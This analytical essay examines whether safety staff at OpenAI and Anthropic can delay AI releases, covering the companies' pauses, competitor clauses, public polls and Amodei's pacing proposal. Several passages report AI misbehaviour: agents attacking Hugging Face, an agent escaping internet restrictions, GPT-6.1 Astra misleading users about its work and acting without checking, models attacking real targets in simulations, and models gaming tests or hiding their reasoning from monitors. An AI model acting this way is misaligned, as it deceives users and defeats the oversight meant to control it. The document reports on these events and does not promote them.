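A similar dispute had followed the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it wasn't clear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment, after taking out the sensitive parts. OpenAI denied dismissing him over the security concerns he had raised.

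Employers have accused six researchers, including Margaret Mitchell at Google, of mishandling information. Companies may be using confidentiality rules to remove critics, or safety researchers may break these rules more often because their work requires them to consult outsiders. We could find out by checking what happened to engineers and salespeople who did similar things.

### OpenAI's pauses

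OpenAI has also put safety ahead of a planned release. In July 2025 it indefinitely postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). It released the model less than four weeks later.

The interruptions of 2026 were more serious. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research projects where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which projects could restart. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

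In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%. Staff were expected to stop an activity if it set off a top-priority alarm that they could not show to be false within 30 minutes. OpenAI admitted that the extra security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

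OpenAI's handling of Astra, the model then closest to release, shows how a company can partly satisfy both safety concerns and product plans. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after strengthening its safeguards. Businesses got the model first so that they could fix their own security flaws (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)).

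Later that month, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). As of 17 November, the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money. But most of them came after something had already gone wrong, so they are better evidence that the company reacts to accidents than that its safety staff can stop a project beforehand. Staff may have had influence in another way, because they could quit. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

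### Whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release, but kept the base model to build later versions from it. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since called the decision a postponement. That is nearly right for customers, who waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, but OpenAI never released the version that failed its tests.

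Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* why the company had cancelled its next model. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs by itself. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without checking with them, even when using an outside service could be risky. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," she said, as quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. OpenAI wanted a model that respected its limits and still kept working when a task became difficult.

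OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the clearest recent case of a company withdrawing a nearly finished product because of safety tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI announced the decision just before its annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He gives OpenAI credit but thinks governments should make such decisions, because a competitor might choose differently.

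The case is a less clear example of safety overriding commercial interests. A business customer doesn't want an assistant that lies about whether it finished the accounts, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. OpenAI also kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. On the day the news broke, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

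### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it began offering Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and other companies' products had narrowed. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and gained a very large lead in users. Anthropic probably gave up a lot of money by waiting, and the wait did not prevent the race it had been reluctant to start.

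In summer 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some evaluations after their models broke into real systems, according to Fortune. In a 186-page report published on 14 August, Anthropic concluded that it could keep working on its most capable models without a pause, as long as it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI announced a pause four days later, and Axios noted that the companies had swapped their usual roles.

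The same report described a stronger model, "Model 2", which Anthropic used heavily inside the company and had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to sell (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)), so the lack of a planned release doesn't show restraint, and Model 2 doesn't belong in the table.

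By November Anthropic had become more cautious. Exame reports that the company tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some tests in which models had internet access. On 30 November it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. No public information shows whether its safety staff had asked for a delay or, if they had, how long they wanted it to be.

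### The Axios report on unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests.

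Insiders worried most about two problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Companies have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

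OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might delay its work at its own expense and had already postponed pretraining a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report contains no answer from executives to the charge that they might put profit first.

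Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but very few for companies with thousands of employees. Mills did not say how many worked at each company, and "many employees" could mean 5% or 50%. Unnamed sources can speak more freely, but nobody can check their interests. The report shows serious disagreement inside both companies, but not that managers have overruled anyone, because neither company had released the models in question.

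Anthropic makes a good point about internal models. An unreleased OpenAI model helped attack Hugging Face, so a safety team that wins an argument about a release date may still lose the more important one about training the model or using it internally.

### How written policies deal with competitors

Companies have also decided in advance what to do if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version it adopted in April 2025, covers the case of another developer releasing a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it:

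- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic had included a similar clause six months earlier, in a footnote to its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

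The February 2026 revision made this reasoning central to the policy. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements. It now argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to *TIME*, Anthropic now promises a delay only if its leaders think it is ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

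The argument for lowering safety standards because competitors already have is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions for a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company that refuses to give them prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each badly aligned model adds another chance of a serious accident. Suppose each company's model has an independent 5% chance of causing one. With one model the overall risk is 5%, and with four it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A company that lowered its standards because three others already had would add nearly as much risk as the first did.

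OpenAI's conditions are stricter than a simple promise to match competitors, and outsiders could object because OpenAI would have to announce any change. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Leaders can therefore reject safety staff's advice without breaking the policy. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which Axios traced back to 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

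Rivals can also take business that a careful company turns down. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left too much room for military use.

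### How much the public cases can show

The eleven cases show that both outcomes happen, but they can't show which is more common. Resignations make news, but an engineer who agrees to drop a test to meet a launch date usually tells nobody. The public learned that OpenAI had overridden its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update only because users noticed how badly the chatbot was flattering them.

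The public also doesn't hear about problems that safety staff get fixed without delaying a product. If a safety researcher finds a fault in March and an engineer fixes it in April, the company has no delay to announce.

A resignation isn't always a sign of defeat. Jacob Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners when he left, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. By the end of August 2026, four people who had held senior ethics or safety posts at OpenAI had left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Axios treated these departures as a sign of trouble but did not give the reasons for them.

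Former employees may want to justify leaving, promote a new employer or hurt an old one. Some have also had reason to keep quiet, because until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. After reporters exposed the clause, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never enforced it. Companies want to reassure customers, investors and regulators, and their lawyers may prevent them from answering an accusation fully. The most reliable evidence is what people and companies say or do against their own interests, such as Kokotajlo giving up his shares or OpenAI admitting to delays in its research.

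Outside ratings don't resolve conflicts between safety staff and product plans. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, with a D+ for both on existential safety. The index grades companies' policies, risk management and disclosures, but a company with excellent written policies could still ignore its safety team whenever a launch was due.

### Records that would settle the question

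A company could log every formal request by safety staff to delay, change or cancel something. Each entry would record the date, the evidence for the request, what granting it would cost, who decided, what they decided and what happened afterwards.

| | Requests | Accepted | Partly accepted | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| The full log | 60 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 17% |

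Here the public record makes the company look worse than it is, because one refusal led to a resignation and most of the accepted requests stayed private. With different numbers, the record could just as easily make the company look better than it is. Knowing the share of requests accepted wouldn't be enough to judge the company, since overruling one objection about biological weapons could matter more than accepting fifty about wording. Staff who expect to lose may also stop objecting, so an outside organization would have to survey them confidentially about the objections they never made.

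Some of these records probably exist. OpenAI could publish how many of its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations its leaders rejected each year, and Anthropic could do the same for the advice it gets before a release. An independent auditor could check the originals without revealing technical secrets. Companies could also report how much computing power each safety team was promised, asked for and received, to prevent another dispute like Leike's.

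Assessing the October dismissals requires different evidence. An arbitrator acceptable to both sides could review OpenAI's investigation, the rules in force when the three researchers acted, and the relevant messages. The arbitrator should also see how OpenAI treated employees outside the safety teams who opened an email they shouldn't have or shared too much with a partner. If those employees kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would be much harder to believe.

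## Whether safety researchers and the public want the same things

Most people affected by AI don't work for an AI company and have no say in when one releases a model. Safety researchers often say they are protecting these people, and polls seem to support them, since most Americans think AI is developing too fast. But Americans also use AI more every year. Polls measure only what people say they want, which can differ from what they use, and either can differ from what would benefit them.

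Between April and November 2025, the share of US adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Opinion of AI did not improve as use rose. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that roughly one in four adults now use chatbots daily, but that more adults expect AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports rising use and worsening opinion.

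People can use AI and still mean what they tell pollsters about it, just as someone can drive to work every day and still want a speed limit. Some people use AI because their employer expects it, and others will feel its effects without using it. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He can't prevent that by avoiding chatbots. Use is also a poor guide to what is good for people, because they rate flattering chatbots highly even when the flattery makes them less willing to apologize.

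### The polls of autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

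This is close to what many safety researchers want, but the summer's rogue agents don't seem to have caused it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans already thought so in February, before those incidents. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in early May. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but its result is close to the others. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote at the time that the poll seemed to show popular opinion diverging from elite opinion. By September 2026, part of the elite had moved towards the public's view.

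The gap between Democrats and Republicans may have grown. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump publicly rejected a slowdown between the two polls, which may have influenced Republicans, but the pollsters recruit people differently, and a single comparison can't establish the cause.

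The concern extends beyond the United States. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that 45–51% in each country thought AI was already good enough and that further development should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31–40% wanted development to continue for its significant benefits. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, which is too close to half to be sure of a majority, although Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes the results as majority support.

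Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country also saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. The public may be no more pessimistic than AI researchers, whose median estimate of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2023, because the poll did not define "moderate" numerically. Someone who considers a 5% chance of extinction a moderate risk would agree with the median researcher. On average, only 12% of the public thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

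### How wording and China change the answers

CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, starting the day after Public First finished its poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that people preferred to slow it down. Public First found about half in favor of a pause. Stopping completely is more drastic than pausing, but the options offered could alone explain much of the difference.

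If 10 of 100 people want AI development to pause, 55 want it to go more slowly and 35 are happy with the present pace, a poll offering all three options will find 10% support for a pause. If a second poll offers only a pause or continued development, and 40 of the 55 who wanted a slower pace choose the pause, support for it rises to 50% although nobody has changed their mind. A campaigner for a ban and an AI company could then each accurately quote a poll that favors their position.

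Rivalry with China matters even more, because a question can present it as a reason to hurry, one priority among many, or an acceptable downside.

| Poll | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | How important is competing with countries like China as a government priority? | Slightly under half said extremely or very important |
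| CBS News, September 2026 | Does the US need to develop AI faster than China? | Most said yes |
| Politico, September 2026 | Is it acceptable to fall behind other countries if that means developing AI more safely? | A majority in several countries said yes |

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between caution and staying ahead, and far more chose caution. CBS News let people choose both, and most did. The two goals are compatible if China slows down too, or if the United States has enough of a lead to slow down and remain ahead. American voters control neither condition, so support for a slowdown could fall if China refused to join one. Irtafax reports that among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, but almost half said the country must not fall behind even if keeping its lead meant taking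 risks.

The polls show that Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI and that few want it to go faster, but not how much people would give up for a slower pace. In AP-NORC's poll, respondents could call human control, jobs and economic growth all very important without having to choose between them.

### What experts and AI company staff expect

Pew Research Center compared the American public with AI experts in two surveys published in April 2025. Its *Methodology* (2025) reports that 5,410 adults from Pew's regular panel answered one survey in August 2024. About 1,000 experts, whom Pew found mainly through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences, answered the other. They were specialists in AI generally, and few of them would have been safety researchers.

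The experts were much more hopeful. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Nearly half of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while about half of the public were more concerned than excited. The widest practical disagreement was over jobs, which 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce. O'Donovan and colleagues later found a similar gap between researchers' and the British public's views of AI's benefits.

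But in both groups, a little under 60% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. An AI expert can be confident about the technology and still doubt that companies will handle it well without rules.

Anthropic made a different comparison in *The AI expectations gap*, published on 16 October 2026. It polled its own staff and US adults that August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff include engineers and salespeople as well as safety researchers, and the company probably attracts people with high expectations of AI.

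Because of this gap, safety researchers and the public may agree less than they appear to. Many safety researchers want to slow AI down because they expect it to become far more capable within a few years. Most Americans don't expect even the Nobel-level discovery by 2030, yet most still think the pace is too fast. They must have other reasons, which a policy that satisfied the researchers might not address.

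### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The argument over pace became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which he took as a warning about more capable agents.

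Amodei had not supported the call for a pause in 2023. He thought that studying the models of that time to learn how to align a dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He estimated that an extra year or two, if they used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe. It has three steps:

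1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices while it trains models as well as before it releases them. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind could break antitrust law, so they would need government support.
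3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China, and look for ways to check that everyone complies.

The steps depend on one another. A company that slows down because its competitor has promised to do the same needs to check whether the competitor kept the promise, and evaluators inside both companies could make that possible.

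Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supported restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft of models. He thinks the American lead makes slowing down feasible. To China, this plan looks like a request to slow down from someone who is also trying to restrict its access to chips.

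### Who agreed and who objected

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too. The next day he wrote that companies did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express. He expected AI progress to remain rapid but slower than it could have been. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Musk had suggested that companies test one another's models before release, because competitors understand the technology and have a reason to point out flaws. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and promoted his own plan for an industry-funded standards body, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

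Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported outside evaluators and careful pacing but added conditions. He wanted both open and closed models to be able to thrive, the benefits to spread across countries and companies, and more than a handful of organizations to be in control. Microsoft builds its own AI but also buys it from the leading companies, so it has an interest in not depending on them. His colleague Mustafa Suleyman shared the aim of safe development but thought Anthropic made the risks worse by treating its Claude models too much like people.

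David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, doubted that the companies' motives were purely altruistic. If they didn't want superintelligence, he wrote, they could agree not to build it, without demanding their preferred regulations in return. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed their own work without a new law, which supports his point. But antitrust law might forbid an agreement between competitors. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation.

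Mark Zuckerberg argued that each company already had enough reason to be careful. Customers won't use an agent they can't trust, he wrote, and a company whose model causes harm faces significant liability. Meta had delayed its Muse agent to improve security without asking anyone else to do the same. He also said most of Meta's computing power went into products for users rather than self-improving AI.

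This is the shared-goal argument used as a reason not to coordinate, and it has the same weakness when the harm falls on strangers or exceeds what a company could pay. Meta's own history only partly supports relying on liability. Thomas notes that a few weeks earlier Meta had agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Courts can evidently make carelessness expensive, but the claims took years to settle, and Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

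Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that speed versus safety is a false choice. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that he advised companies to move as fast as they could, but to stop and get it right if a product seemed out of control. Nvidia earns more when companies train more models. Al Bayan's *رهان المليارات.. زوكربيرغ وهوانغ يرفضان فرملة الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that President Trump telephoned Huang on 14 September, while Huang was on stage discussing Amodei's proposal, and said that the United States would not let anyone slow the race. Huang agreed. Trump also said that the country already had safeguards and that China would benefit from doubts about AI.

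Trump thought a slowdown would help China, but Chinese state media objected for nearly the opposite reason. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, which saw the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the United States dominant. Each side's suspicion that the other would gain an advantage is the main obstacle to Amodei's third step.

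Smaller developers worried about being governed by larger ones. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, compared the leading companies to a cartel that wanted to set the rules for everyone. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which was attacked in July, said that a few companies could not solve AI safety behind closed doors. But he did not reject the plan, and his company asked to join Anthropic's evaluator program.

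Altman, Musk and Hassabis, whose companies build frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, so the dispute was not between safety researchers and developers. Opponents of the call included a president, a chipmaker, a rival developer and a start-up. Safety advocates were also divided. Those who want a ban on superintelligence think pacing is far too weak, while Amodei has since repeated that he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

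Commercial position explains some of this. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect their lead. Meta and Cohere were behind, and Nvidia sells to all of them. But Musk supported the plan even though his company was also behind. We can't judge whether a slowdown is wise from the companies' self-interest, but that self-interest is a good reason to let someone else write the rules.

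### What followed the September dispute

On 29 September six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Nadella attended but didn't sign. Under the accord, companies are supposed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of oversight.

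People who had disagreed two weeks earlier could all sign the accord because it left out the part they disputed. It includes a version of Amodei's outside evaluators, but none of its four layers limits how fast companies make AI more capable. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. The accord is voluntary, though it leaves open the possibility that its measures might later become law. Trump called it morally binding but still described AI as a race with one winner and probably no second place.

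There has been some progress on the other steps. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and the White House has announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits are the most ambitious of these. They would stop a company from handing AI research over to AI entirely, even if no rival had voluntarily agreed to the same limits.

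In polls, most Americans agree with Amodei that AI is moving too fast, and most also share Trump's wish to stay ahead of China. But neither camp's main proposal would do much for the truck driver, because a slower and better-supervised AI industry could still automate his job.

### Who may speak for the public

Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. Zuckerberg said Meta was doing what was right for people. Trump has a better claim to speak for the public than either of them because he was elected, but AP-NORC found that only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

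People don't agree on who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 82% of voters didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Opinion may have changed between the polls, or some voters may have chosen the industry because they trusted politicians even less. CBS News found that people wanted companies and government to share responsibility, and wanted government to do more to restrict AI than to promote it. In its May poll, two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately (*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

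The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 was about the same problem. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already supplied Claude for military and intelligence work, but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved.

The department argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that elected leaders and their appointees answer for military decisions, while a company answers to its owners. It said officers could not plan an operation around software whose supplier might object to how they used it. It also said it had no intention of using Claude in the ways Anthropic feared, so it saw no need for a contractor's permission.

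Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, it argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. A government can lawfully buy records of where people go, what they read and whom they meet. No agency has the staff to assemble these records into a file on every citizen, but AI could do it cheaply. "Any lawful purpose" might therefore permit surveillance that voters never considered when their representatives wrote the law.

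The department's argument about democracy is strong. Nobody elected Amodei, and if every AI company adopted the same terms, a few executives would in effect be making military policy. That is close to what Gomez feared they would do to the AI industry. But when a supplier refuses to sell for one purpose, a government can normally buy elsewhere, as the department soon did from OpenAI. The department went further and punished Anthropic for its terms by labelling it a supply chain risk. It had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a security risk.

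Anthropic has asked the government for binding limits on AI companies while setting its own limits on the government. These positions are consistent if the aim is to prevent anyone from gaining too much power through AI, which many safety leaders now consider a top priority. But they also let Anthropic decide when to obey the government. Congress could take that decision away from both the company and the department by writing explicit rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a public decision would be better than leaving the matter to either of them.

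### Jobs, privacy and other public priorities

Americans' reasons for worrying about AI overlap only partly with the topics safety teams study. In 2025, 57% of US adults rated the risks of AI to society as high, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025). Pew asked those people to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, at 27%, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships, for example by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. That last group is about 10% of all adults and includes people who thought regulators would be too slow.

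Like the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, the public has more than one worry about AI. Eight in ten Americans want human control to be a government priority. But safety researchers who cite that figure should remember that many of the same people were thinking about their children's schoolwork or their own jobs when they said AI was risky.

The idea that safety research serves the public is hardest to defend on jobs. Quinnipiac University found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A safety team can do little for them, because an AI model that puts people out of work by following instructions well is doing what its developer and buyer intended. Better alignment may speed up job losses. An employer who would not trust an unreliable agent with the company's accounts might replace three bookkeepers with a reliable agent. Anthropic studies the economic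 effects of AI, and Amodei lists economic disruption among AI's main risks, but governments and employers decide on unemployment pay, retraining and who receives the profits.

The public's interests conflict here as well. CBS News reports that more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, although they expected it to reduce the number of jobs overall. Slower adoption would protect some workers but deny others a useful tool. Consumers might also lose cheaper services, and patients might wait longer for new treatments. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (2025) found that many Americans wanted AI to help develop medicines, forecast the weather and search for financial crimes, but majorities wanted it to play no role in advising people about faith or judging whether two people could fall in love. A single national speed for AI would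 serve these preferences poorly, because people want AI in some parts of life and not in others.

Safety teams and users can conflict over privacy. To catch someone planning a biological attack, a company has to examine its customers' conversations, most of which are harmless and some of which are about illness, marriage or debt. Automated classifiers reduce how much employees need to read, but somebody must still review the serious alarms. A user may want dangerous people caught and also want nobody to see her own questions, and a company that can't tell in advance which users are dangerous can't fully satisfy both wishes. It can limit how long it keeps the records and who may open them, and it can decline to use them for advertising. Stronger safety research won't settle those choices, and an expert on deceptive AI has no special authority over how much privacy other people should give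 up.
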